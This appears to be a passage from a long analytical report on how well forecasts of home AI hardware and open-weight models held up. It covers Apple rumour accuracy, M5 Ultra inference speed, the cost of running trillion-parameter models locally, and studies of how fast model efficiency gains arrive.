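Such scores depend heavily on what counts as a claim. In October 2020, after one Apple event, AppleTrack credited the leaker Jon Prosser with 69 correct claims and 6 incorrect ones, raising his score from 74.5 to 85.2 percent. Those figures imply that the site had previously judged only about 50 of his claims, so one event accounted for more than half of his record at that point. By March 2022 his score had dropped to 69 percent.

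The scores also don't seem to account for how early a claim was. Gurman reported an M3 Ultra a day before Apple announced it, and this would count as one correct claim, the same as a correct report made a year ahead, even though only the year-ahead report would have helped a buyer.

In *How Accurate are Apple Rumors?*, the blogger Matt Birchler (2022) looked back after 14 months at every new rumour that MacRumors published in January 2021. Of the 22 rumours, he judged 15 correct and 3 wrong, and could not yet settle the other 4. He therefore found 83 percent of the settled rumours correct, close to Gurman's score on AppleTrack.

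Most of these rumours concern features, such as a memory card slot on the next MacBook Pro. Only five of the 22 headlines include a date, and they did much worse:

| Headline's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| MacBook Pro to lose its Touch Bar in 2021 | Came true that October |
| New iPad mini in March 2021 | September 2021, 6 months late |
| Thinner MacBook Air, possibly in the second half of 2021 | July 2022, more than 6 months late |
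| Headset, possibly in 2022 | February 2024, more than a year late |
| MacBook Air with a mini-LED screen in 2022 | A new Air came in 2022, without that screen |

Birchler counted the iPad mini as a success because the headline was right about the design. Five headlines are a small sample, but all three late products were at least six months late, which is a larger error than most of the errors for the M5 Ultra.

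Gurman's earliest counted predictions follow the same pattern. At 18, he made eight predictions for Apple's 2012 developer conference, and seven were correct, according to Elmer-DeWitt's *WWDC* (2014). The eighth was that the iMac and MacBook Air would get high-resolution Retina screens, which Apple did not add to the iMac until 2014 or to the MacBook Air until 2018.

Nobody seems to have kept a full count since. In the forum thread *Is Max Tech the real messiah*, users disagreed about whether Gurman was right 85 percent or 50 percent of the time, and one pointed out that the tracker had not changed since 2022. MacRumors' *WWDC 2025 Rumor Report Card* (2025) graded that year's leaks, but readers objected that it left out Gurman's mistakes. They also noticed that one leaker got an F for predicting something that never appeared, while MacRumors and the website 9to5Mac got a C-minus for the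 same kind of error.

Wccftech at least gives each claim a percentage rating beforehand. It gave 85 percent to an M5 Ultra Mac Studio arriving in 2026, which happened. In *Apple’s Local LLM Revenue To Suffer Major Hit*, Sohail gave 75 percent to a delay until the last quarter of the year, but the machine went on sale nine days before that quarter began. Readers would need dozens of such ratings to know whether they are reliable.

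Leaks from suppliers are no more reliable for dates. MacRumors' *MacWhispers Done?* (2003) reported that the site MacWhispers had tried to work out release dates from information supplied by the makers of Apple's parts, and gave up after a month. Its operators found suppliers surprisingly poor sources. Suppliers know what they are making, but Apple decides when to sell the finished computer.

### The same chip at different speeds

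A forecaster who had known every specification of the M5 Ultra in advance, including the exact bandwidth, could have used the decode formula to calculate a ceiling of 30 tokens a second for a dense 40 GB model and 80 for the 15 GB Qwen3.8 27B. Both ceilings are 50 percent higher than the M3 Ultra's.

Other measurements of the same upgrade give very different figures. Engadget's reviewer found the new machine 20 to 30 percent faster than the M3 Ultra in general benchmarks. Apple (2026) claims that it reads prompts up to four times as fast because of matrix circuits that the basic M5 already had in October 2025. A careful forecaster could therefore have expected a large gain in prompt-reading speed, although rumour articles mostly listed cores and memory.

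Xataka, a Spanish technology site, spent more than a month testing a machine with 256 GB of memory, using seven models and seven inference engines. The machine cost €16,329 with 8 TB of storage. The testers warn that the first token can take minutes to appear when the prompt is 128,000 tokens long.

In November, Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* compared a $12,300 Mac Studio, with the top M5 Ultra and 256 GB of memory, with Dell computers that are nearly identical to Nvidia's DGX Spark and cost about $10,000 each. On the Mac, the reviewers first ran GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model from the same family as Osman's GLM 5.2, with llama.cpp, the most widely used engine for home machines. They then switched to TensorFold, a newer engine, and a 4-bit version of the model made for Apple's chips. The Mac wrote three times as fast on average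 and took much less time to read prompts.

The comparison changed the model file as well as the engine, so the engine may not account for the whole speedup, but the hardware was identical. Two generations of chip design had given the Mac Studio 50 percent more bandwidth, while a change of software tripled its writing speed on this model. A forecast based on perfectly accurate specifications could therefore have been off by a factor of three, depending on which program the owner had installed.

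No similar fix existed for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Tom's Hardware could run on the Mac only with llama.cpp, in a version compressed to 2 bits. The Mac took 10 to 25 minutes to process the longest prompts. Two linked Dell machines, running TensorFold with settings that enthusiasts had worked out, took less than five minutes.

The linked machines also generated text faster, even though the Mac reads its memory more than four times as fast as either of them. They could use speculative decoding, but the Mac couldn't, because its 256 GB of memory held DeepSeek but had no room for the draft model that speculative decoding needs. The reviewers expect Mac owners to close some of the gap by writing better software.

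### Why agents spend their time reading

An agent reads much more than it writes, unlike a chatbot, which reads a short question and writes a long answer. To fix a fault in a program, an agent opens files, runs a test, reads the error messages, changes a line and runs the test again. The commands it writes are short, but the files and messages it reads can be very long, and the model rereads the history at each step. As a result, Qwen3.8 27B read 77 tokens for each one it wrote in Artificial Analysis's tests.

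The time this takes on a home machine follows from the two speeds:

seconds per written token = new tokens read ÷ reading speed + 1 ÷ writing speed

An M5 Ultra has twice the graphics cores of an M5 Max, so it should sustain about 90 trillion operations a second, twice the estimate for the M5 Max. With Qwen3.8 27B, it would read about 1,670 tokens a second by the prefill formula, and it writes at most 80 a second. Reading a token therefore takes about a twentieth as long as writing one, but an agent reads far more than 20 tokens for each one it writes. The share of time spent reading depends on how much of the input the software can reuse.

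| Share of the input that the software reuses | New tokens read per token written | Reading time | Writing time | Share of time spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77 | 46 ms | 12.5 ms | 79% |
| 75 percent | 19 | 11.5 ms | 12.5 ms | 48% |
| 95 percent | 4 | 2.3 ms | 12.5 ms | 16% |

If the software can't reuse stored results for any of the input, doubling the computing speed would cut the agent's time by 39 percent, while doubling the memory bandwidth would cut it by only 11 percent. Reading the input takes more than half of the time unless the software can reuse results for about three quarters of it. Good engines often can, but an agent that opens many new files has less to reuse, and some programs discard the stored results when the conversation changes near the beginning.

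The gain from one chip to the next also depends on reuse. If Apple's claim of fourfold faster prefill holds, the M5 Ultra would by this calculation be about 3.5 times as fast as the M3 Ultra with no reuse, and almost twice as fast with 95 percent reuse. A forecast based only on bandwidth would have been 1.5 times.

Tom's Hardware ran Qwen3.8 27B under llama.cpp on a Mac and a Dell, using AgentPerf-Local, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that replays recorded agent sessions. The Mac finished in just under half the time that a single Dell took. It has 4.4 times the Dell's memory bandwidth, so it would have needed less than a quarter of the time if writing speed had decided the result, but most of the work in this benchmark is reading. The Mac used 16 percent less electricity for the whole job.

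The result was different for the larger model, GLM 5.3 Flash. Under llama.cpp, the Mac generated text faster than two linked Dell machines but took longer to process the prompts. The reviewers judged that the pair would probably still finish each step of an agent's work first. With TensorFold, the Mac processed prompts almost as fast as the pair. Two machines of that kind cost at least $15,000 in November 2026, about 25 percent more than the Mac Studio. The pair that Tom's Hardware tested cost about $20,000.

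## Running trillion-parameter models at home

The models Tom's Hardware ran on its Mac Studio were the small versions in their families. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters or more, and some people want to run one at home no matter how well a smaller model scores.

Kimi K2.6 is the best test of running a trillion-parameter model at home, because people have tried it on their own machines. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released it in April 2026. It has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The newsletter article *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* placed it just behind the best closed models of the time.

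### The arithmetic for Kimi K2.6

Moonshot publishes the experts, which make up nearly all of the model, in 4 bits. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* lists a lossless file of 595 GB and a 4-bit one of 584 GB. A 2-bit version, with the most important layers kept at 8 bits, takes up 340 GB. That much compression noticeably degrades the model. In Unsloth's measurements, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, rose from 1.84 at 4 bits to 2.41 at 2 bits. Unsloth still recommends the 2-bit file as a good balance of size and quality.

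At 4 bits, the 32 billion active parameters come to about 18.7 GB. An M5 Ultra reads 1,228 GB a second, so it can write at most

1,228 ÷ 18.7 ≈ 66 tokens per second

At 2 bits the limit is about 113, or somewhat less, because the layers kept at 8 bits are among those that every token uses. Reading a 50,000-token prompt takes the same amount of arithmetic at either precision. With 90 trillion usable operations a second, the estimate for the M5 Ultra, that is

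50,000 × 2 × 32 billion ÷ 90 trillion ≈ 36 seconds

The table repeats the calculation for two other large models. The parameter counts come from Moonshot AI's official model description, *Kimi K3*, and Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA on Mac* (2026).

| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Ceiling on writing at 1,228 GB/s | Time to read 50,000 tokens |
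|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 584 GB | 66 tokens/s | 36 seconds |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 493 GB | 48 tokens/s | 47 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | about 1.4 TB | 24 tokens/s | 2 minutes |

No Mac has enough memory to run any of the three models at 4 bits, since even Muse Spark Open leaves too little of the 512 GB for the context.

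Other models of this size came out in the same months. The investor Tunguz lists Thinking Machines' Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, and a preview of Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the French company's release on 29 October. Mistral says that Large 4 needs 47 percent fewer tokens per task than the best open model to reach a comparable score (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026). On a slow home machine, that would save about as much time as a chip that generates tokens nearly twice as fast.

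### How large are the closed models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose how many parameters their best models have, so outsiders estimate the number from prices and from the memory of the servers the companies probably use. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, assumes that Anthropic's Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters. Mythos's price was five times that of Claude Opus 4, which the author thinks could reflect the real cost of running such a large model on servers that don't quite suit it. The author expects the cost to fall to twice that of Opus with enough of Nvidia's newer GB300 racks.

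A GB300 rack has 72 chips with 288 GB each, or almost 21 TB, so a 10-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would fill about half of its memory. The estimate that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters is plausible, but price is weak evidence of size because a model half as large with a higher profit margin could cost customers the same. If the estimate is right, Mythos would need 5.4 TB at 4 bits, or eleven 512 GB Mac Studios, which would cost about $245,000.

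### On a single Mac Studio

A 512 GB Mac can run Kimi K2.6 if the owner accepts more compression. oMLX's *Kimi-K2.6DQ3_K_M-q8*, a user's benchmark of an M3 Ultra, used a version that takes up about 440 GB, or 3.5 bits per parameter. The Mac wrote 20 tokens a second after a short prompt, about a third of the ceiling set by its memory bandwidth. After a 32,000-token prompt, the speed fell to 13.6 tokens a second.

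The M3 Ultra read prompts much more slowly than the prefill formula predicts. It processed the long prompt at 122 tokens a second, so a 50,000-token prompt would take at least seven minutes. The formula gives under two and a half minutes, if the M3 Ultra sustains a quarter of the M5 Ultra's speed. Apple found that the M5 Ultra produced its first token up to 4.6 times as fast as the M3 Ultra and wrote 1.6 times as fast. Those tests used dense models, but if the ratios hold for K2.6, the M5 Ultra would read the 50,000-token prompt in about a minute and a half and write about 32 tokens a second.

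Compressing the model further doesn't shorten the wait. oMLX's *Kimi-K2.6-Med-JANGTQ* describes a version that needs 186 GB with a long prompt, so it could fit on a 256 GB machine. On the same M3 Ultra, this version took 446 seconds to read 32,000 tokens, longer than the larger file took. This is probably because the program has to unpack the parameters before using them.

Smaller machines can stream experts from the drive. In March, Willison (2026) described a report of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model of the same size, running on a MacBook Pro with 96 GB of memory. A drive that reads 7 GB a second would take more than two seconds to load all the active parameters for one token, so the speed depends on how many are already in memory.

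### Linking several machines

Computers can split a model in two ways. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the layers, as the two linked MacBooks did with DeepSeek V4 Flash. This makes room for a larger model but doesn't speed up text generation. In tensor parallelism, each machine holds a slice of every layer. All the machines work on the same token at once and exchange partial results many times for each token.

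Those exchanges are small, so the delay before each one starts matters more than the speed of the cable. Geerling (2025) reports in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that this delay fell from 300 microseconds to under 50 with a feature Apple added in late 2025, which lets one Mac read another's memory directly. If each of Kimi K3's 93 layers needs two exchanges, a 300-microsecond delay would by itself limit the cluster to 18 tokens a second. A 50-microsecond delay would raise that limit to over 100.

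Geerling linked four M3 Ultra machines lent by Apple, with 1.5 TB of memory in total and a combined price of just under $40,000. The cluster generated about 30 tokens a second with Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model too large for any one of the machines. According to AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost*, a smaller model, DeepSeek V3.1, ran at 21.1 tokens a second on one machine, 27.8 on two and 32.5 on four, so four times the hardware gave about one and a half times the speed.

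In August, Apple claimed up to three times faster inference from four linked Mac Studios than from one. Geerling's older chips and unfinished software may explain some of the difference, but the fact that Apple's figure is a maximum probably explains more. In Apple's own test, four M5 Ultra machines generated 36 tokens a second with Muse Spark Open. That is fast enough to read comfortably, but below the 48 that a single M5 Ultra could theoretically reach if the model fitted in its memory.

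Memory costs less when it is split across more machines. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, points out that two 256 GB machines are cheaper than one with 512 GB. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) puts four 256 GB machines, enough to run Muse Spark Open, at roughly $38,000. Two 512 GB machines have the same total memory but cost about $44,600 and have half as many chips.

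The price doesn't include the owner's time. Geerling had to connect each Mac to every other one because he couldn't find a Thunderbolt 5 switch. He also found that macOS would install system upgrades only if somebody clicked through them on screen, and some of his tests crashed the machines. The set-up described in *Tensor-Parallel Serving Across Two Mac Studios*, a user's guide, took many hours and several reboots.

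### Ordinary memory and graphics cards

A server with ordinary memory is the cheapest way to hold the whole model at 4 bits. A processor with twelve channels of DDR5 reads about 614 GB a second, six times as much as a desktop PC, so it can generate at most 33 tokens a second with K2.6. At Engadget's autumn 2026 price, 768 GB of memory alone would cost about $10,400, and server modules usually cost more than desktop ones. At Micro Center's 2025 price, the same amount would have cost less than $2,400.

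Such a server is slow to read prompts because its processor does far less arithmetic per second than a graphics chip. If it sustains 5 trillion operations a second, reading a 50,000-token prompt takes about 11 minutes. A graphics card in the same machine can take over much of that work. Unsloth's rule of thumb is that ordinary and graphics memory together should roughly equal the size of the model file. With less, the model still runs, but more slowly.

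Running a model entirely on graphics cards is the fastest option and the most expensive. K2.6 at 4 bits would fill 19 RTX 5090s, which together cost about $179,000 at October 2026 prices. A forum commenter, reilly3000, estimated in December 2025 that $50,000 would buy a workstation with 384 GB of graphics memory that writes more than 80 tokens a second. The commenter said it could only run models with fewer than 400 billion parameters, which is true at 8 bits. At 4 bits it holds about 700 billion parameters, and at 2 bits K2.6 would fit. The 4-bit version of K2.6 needs seven of the workstation's cards instead of four, or about $87,500 at the commenter's price per card.

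| Set-up | Price | Model | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One M3 Ultra Mac Studio, 512 GB | $9,499 in 2025, no longer sold | Kimi K2.6, 3.5 bits | 20 tokens/s |
| One M5 Ultra Mac Studio, 512 GB | $22,299 | Kimi K2.6, 3.5 bits | about 32 tokens/s (estimate) |
| Four linked M3 Ultra machines, 1.5 TB | just under $40,000 in 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | about 30 tokens/s |
| Four linked M5 Ultra machines | about $38,000 with 256 GB each | Muse Spark Open, 4 bits | 36 tokens/s |
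| Server with 768 GB of DDR5 | $10,400 for the memory alone | Kimi K2.6, 4 bits | at most 33 tokens/s |

Almost no one can run Kimi K3 at home. Three 512 GB Macs, costing about $67,000 in total, would hold its parameters but leave little room for the context. Moonshot AI recommends running it on 64 or more data-centre chips (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

### The cost of a million tokens

Data centres have a large cost advantage because they process requests in batches, so one copy of the parameters serves many people at once. In Vultr's *Kimi-K2.5 (1T) Validation Testing* (2026), a server with eight AMD cards processed 446 tokens a second with five requests at a time and 1,777 with 50. More requests than that brought no further gain. The slowest answers took 48 seconds instead of 19.

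SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* gives the cost of running the model on one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. If each user gets 50 tokens a second, each chip processes 3,449 tokens a second. That comes to $0.14 per million tokens at $1.73 an hour, the estimated cost to a large cloud company, and $0.21 at the retail rental price of $2.60 an hour. Both figures count tokens read and written, for requests that read 8,000 and write 1,000, and assume that the chip is always busy.

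On the M3 Ultra, a request of this size, with the same mix of reading and writing, would take about 90 seconds at the speeds oMLX records for an 8,000-token context. If the M5 Ultra reads four times as fast and writes 1.6 times as fast, it would take 43 seconds, processing about 210 tokens a second. To estimate the cost, the table assumes that the $22,299 machine lasts four years, is worth nothing afterwards, draws 300 watts while working and uses electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

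| Kimi K2.6 | Tokens in four years | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, 1 hour a day | 1.1 billion | $20 |
| Mac Studio, 8 hours a day | 8.9 billion | $2.60 |
| Mac Studio, never idle | 27 billion | $0.92 |
| Data centre, always busy | | $0.14 to $0.21 |

Most of the cost difference comes from the Mac's idle time, but even a Mac that runs constantly costs at least four times as much per token as the data centre, and it runs a more compressed model. SemiAnalysis estimates that, for about the same money, the data centre could serve each user 150 tokens a second, five times the Mac's speed.

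The faster M5 Ultra hasn't made tokens cheaper to generate at home. By the same calculation, an M3 Ultra bought for $9,499 in 2025 and run continuously would cost about $0.87 per million tokens. The M5 Ultra is twice as fast, but the memory shortage has more than doubled the price.

People who rent a model pay more than the data centre's cost, though. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for Kimi K3, or $4.33 per million for this mix. A Mac running K2.6 matches that price if it works continuously for almost five hours a day for four years. Someone who uses the Mac for an hour a day pays nearly five times as much per token as a K3 customer, and gets a smaller and older model.

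### Reasons to pay more

Few people buy these machines to save money. Running a model locally keeps the owner's documents at home, and, as Apple advertises, token use isn't metered. Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis* adds that online services can change from one day to the next. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and according to the Russian report on Mistral Large 4, this increased demand for European models that don't depend on American export rules.

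Control is a stronger argument for open weights than for owning the hardware. Someone who has downloaded K2.6 can run it on a rented server and move it to another company if the first raises its prices. Only a machine in the owner's possession protects against losing access to every such company or keeps the text away from all of them. Owners also take on work that a service would do for them. Mistral warns that the safeguards on its online service don't come with the downloaded weights, so anyone running the model has to add their own.

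Agents could make better use of a home machine, since they can work through the night. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, calls the 256 GB model a "dream machine" for agents. If an agent reads 77 tokens for each one it writes, as Qwen3.8 27B did, and the software can reuse stored results for 90 percent of the input, K2.6 would cost about $0.43 per million tokens at eight hours of use a day. This estimate uses speeds scaled from the M3 Ultra's at a 32,000-token context.

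Rented models get cheaper in the same way. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens for input it has already stored, so K3 would cost about $0.76 per million tokens for the same work. The Mac again breaks even at four to five hours of use a day, which is a lot for one person but plausible for a small office or somebody who leaves agents running. Running several agents at once would help further, since eight simultaneous requests raised K2.6's total writing speed on the M3 Ultra by a factor of 2.4.

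### The forecast for 2029

In June 2026, Pateder predicted in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that people would get this level of ability at home without running a model this large. Pateder argues that extra intelligence stops helping with a given task at some point, and that more tasks reach that point as models improve. In this view, Claude Fable 5 is a great advance for difficult programming but no better than earlier models at planning a dinner.

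The forecast then adds two delays, because open-weight models of any size trail the frontier by about four months on benchmarks, and models small enough for a laptop trail further behind. Pateder asks when a model at the level of Fable 5 will run on "today's run-of-the-mill MacBook Air", and gives dates for several levels of ability and amounts of memory, on machines costing $1,000 to $5,000. These dates are for matching benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months.

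The estimate of the first delay has held up well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (May 2026) also found a four-month lag, though a longer one for cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 within weeks of the forecast. By Moonshot's figures, K3 scored 81 to Fable's 87 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, and 44 to 53 on a set of expert-level questions. K3 scored higher on another programming test, 42 to 35, but Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 35 percent of those tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable's score. Moonshot also says users would notice a gap between K3 and the best closed models.

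The second delay is harder to judge because nobody knows how much ability fits into the memory of an ordinary laptop. Models that run on gaming cards have lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months on most benchmarks. Adding Pateder's allowance for real use to the 12 months gives mid-2028, so 2029 leaves some room for a laptop with less memory. The blogger solresol similarly forecasts Mythos-level hacking skills on consumer cards between early 2028 and spring 2029, but this agreement is weak support because both forecasts extrapolate from the same kind of lag.

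Pateder calls the dates conservative because they assume no progress in laptops. They would be if memory prices had stayed the same or fallen, but prices have risen, so the dates may be too early for anyone who hasn't bought the machine yet.

### What could make large open models scarce

The forecast also depends on companies continuing to publish large models, since developers often train small models on the output of large ones. As of late 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Thinking Machines, Meta and Mistral have all released models with about 800 billion parameters or more. Open models have also caught up with proprietary models from far behind before. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scores models relative to the best of their era, which is set at 100. Meta's Llama 2 scored 40, compared with 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, while DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December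 2024.

Money is the most likely reason for this to change. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that the strongest closed models now improve by covering a wider range of work without losing quality, which is extremely expensive. It expects them to advance in directions that open models are unlikely to follow. A company that gives its model away has a harder time recovering the cost of these improvements. The supply of the largest open models has also depended heavily on one developer, Moonshot, which says its Kimi models were the largest for nine of the twelve months before July 2026.

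Governments could also stop companies from publishing model weights. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes what might happen when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as Mythos. In one scenario, the company publishes the weights as usual. In another, it gives selected companies access first. In a third, the model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. The article presents these scenarios as plausible but doesn't judge which is most likely. American sanctions over distillation, which the Treasury secretary threatened in July, could also stop Chinese developers from releasing weights.

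Even if large models stay open, they could become too big to run at home. The LessWrong author expects data centres to serve models of 30 to 70 trillion parameters efficiently once Nvidia's next racks are in place in 2028 or 2029. At 4 bits per parameter, the smallest would take up about 16 TB, the memory of 32 Mac Studios with 512 GB each, which would cost more than $700,000 at October 2026 prices.

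## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Fifteen of the forecasts in the earlier sections are far enough along to check. The last column shows which way each one missed.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion operations a second for $1,000 before 2030 | early 2025, at the RTX 5090's launch price and after inflation | none |
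| Moravec, 1998 | 100 TB of memory in the same machine | 32 GB | about 3,000 times too much |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 20,000 trillion operations a second for $1,000 around 2023 | about a fifteenth of that | hardware slower |
| Cotra, 2020 | AI methods become about 30 percent more efficient a year | about 200 percent a year | models faster |
| Manifold traders, mid-2024 | 35 percent chance of GPT-4's level on an RTX 4090 by March 2025 | between June 2024 and March 2025 | models faster |
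| Nvidia, January 2025 | desktop computer in May 2025, 128 GB, $3,000 | October 2025, 128 GB, $3,999 | 5 months late, 33 percent dearer |
| Hardware Corner, March 2025 | about 3 tokens a second on that computer with a 70-billion-parameter model | 2.7 tokens a second | about 10 percent too fast |
| Enthusiasts, January 2025 | laptops with Nvidia's N1X chip in 2025 | autumn 2026 | most of a year late |
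| Gurman, late 2024 | Mac Studio with M4 Ultra in the second half of 2025 | March 2025, with M3 Ultra | early, with an older chip |
| Gurman, late 2025 | M5 Ultra in the middle of 2026 | September 2026 | about 3 months late |
| Apple rumours, 2025 and 2026 | M5 Ultra with up to 768 GB | 512 GB, for $22,299 | 50 percent too much memory |
| TrendForce, autumn 2025 | memory prices up 8 to 13 percent in the last quarter | its final forecast was 45 to 50 percent | far too cheap |
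| Leakers, 2026 | 24 GB RTX 5080 Super in 2026 | not on sale by early December | late or cancelled |
| Osman, mid-2026 | GLM 5.2's level on an RTX 5090 by late 2027 | within a point on one index in August 2026 | models over a year faster |
| Dborin | an open model level with the frontier on 3 December 2026 | the best open models are still some months behind | models slower |

The table has no row for the 128 GB laptop because its trend became clear only afterwards, and the forecasts from Feng, solresol and Pateder aren't due until 2027 or later.

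### Which links broke

Hardware usually arrived later than forecast. Of the five products with a forecast date, only the 2025 Mac Studio arrived early. Prices were always higher than forecast.

These misses are less independent than the number of rows suggests, because the memory shortage helps explain the missing RTX 5080 Super, the smaller memory of the M5 Ultra, the TrendForce revision and the later price rises on Nvidia's computer. A glut would probably have pushed the price errors the other way. The shortage has also partly undone Moravec's success, since the card that met his target in 2025 cost $9,400 in October 2026, more than $4,500 in 1998 dollars.

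The tendency for products to launch late probably has a more lasting cause. A launch depends on one company finishing the design, finding the parts and choosing to sell, and any of these steps can be delayed. A forecast about model ability comes true as soon as any one of many developers succeeds, so forecasts based on what a typical developer can do tend to be too cautious.

Forecasters who expect the gap to close completely, as Dborin did, make the opposite mistake. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the delay for open models of any size grew slightly between October 2025 and June 2026, to four months.

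The decode formula predicted speed well for dense models and badly for mixtures of experts. Willison (2025) quotes the developer Awni Hannun, who ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on two 512 GB M3 Ultra Macs and got 15 tokens a second. The active parameters take up about 21 GB of the 658 GB file, so the formula gives a ceiling of 39 tokens a second. Kimi reached less than 40 percent of that ceiling, about the same share as gpt-oss-120b in Ollama's test on the DGX Spark. Forecasters can allow for this by cutting the ceiling by at least half for mixtures of experts, though better software can later recover much of the difference.

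### Dividing the gains between chips and models

The table suggests that models contributed more than chips, but it can't say how much more. Several studies have tried to measure the split.

Researchers at Stanford measured intelligence per watt, which relates how well a model answers to the power the machine draws while answering. This suits home machines because a laptop or a small desktop box can get rid of only so much heat. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that intelligence per watt improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 with the hardware held fixed, or about 1.8-fold a year from better models alone.

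Gundlach and colleagues measured money instead. They collected old price lists for AI models from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to October 2025, and took the cheapest provider for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gave the cost of the whole test. GPQA Diamond supplied 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

log(cost of the test) = a + b × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

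where c shows how fast the cost falls for models with the same score. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

The cost per question fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Other researchers had found declines of up to 1,000-fold, partly because they compared prices per token. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per question because it uses more tokens.

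To isolate the contribution of better methods, the study used only open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Dividing the fall in their prices by the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about threefold a year. Any error in the hardware estimate carries over into this figure. The evidence for programming is also thin, with 21 prices from 19 models and a margin of error wide enough to include no progress.

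Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. That is about 0.6 doublings a year, compared with about 1.6 for models. But the chip estimate is for data-centre hardware. Gaming cards offered almost no more ordinary computing speed per dollar between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, so the models' share of the gains must have been larger on home computers.

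Averages also hide how much faster prices fall for new or high-level capabilities, which matters for forecasting. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of achieving the highest GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A study by Epoch AI's Luke Emberson and David Roodman, described in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, followed five benchmarks and found an overall decline of 13-fold a year. The price of a new capability fell 66 percent per quarter at first and 32 percent per quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and then 5-fold a year.

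Some of that early price drop happens because companies cut their markups once competitors offer equivalent models. That part doesn't help people running models at home, who benefit only if a model needs fewer parameters or less arithmetic.

### How fast do others catch up?

Another approach measures the computation used to train a model. It tracks the least training computation any model has used to reach each score on the Intelligence Index, and how quickly that minimum falls. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025, the minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score level. A subjectively weighted average across levels gave 57-fold a year. The standard earlier estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year, but it covered only the first stage of training, leaving out later stages such as reasoning training.

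The 60-fold figure can't be treated as precise, because annual rates at individual score levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Critics pointed out that a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, used so much computation for what they could do that almost any successor would look efficient. Excluding those two lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, a smaller change than the critics expected.

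Other objections are harder to test. Newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. Many closed models are missing because outsiders don't know how much computation they took. Reasoning models also shift some computation from training to use, which makes training look more efficient than the whole system is and means people running them at home wait longer for answers.

A weaker version of the case for faster progress still holds. Its main proponent expected about 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. A critic's forecast for one score level implied about 13-fold progress, and both estimates are far above threefold.

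None of these rates directly measures what fits in a laptop. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule that a model's parameter count grows with the square root of its training computation, so if the computation needed for a given ability falls 16-fold a year, the parameters needed fall fourfold a year.

| Annual fall in training computation | Annual fall in parameters | Parameters halve every |
|---|---|---|
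| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 4-fold | 6 months |
| 57-fold | 7.5-fold | 4 months |

The study of 51 open models that Osman cited found a halving time of three and a half months, slightly shorter than in the most aggressive row of the table. The conversion is crude, though, because developers often train small models for far longer than the rule assumes.

### Chips improve by more than their arithmetic

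Not all of the recent evidence favours models. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, from Epoch AI, estimates how much agent work all the AI chips sold so far could do at once. This capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the chips' peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, says the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The calculation assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones, so memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the links between chips all affect the result. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 does eight times the work of its older H200, a much larger lead than it has in arithmetic speed.

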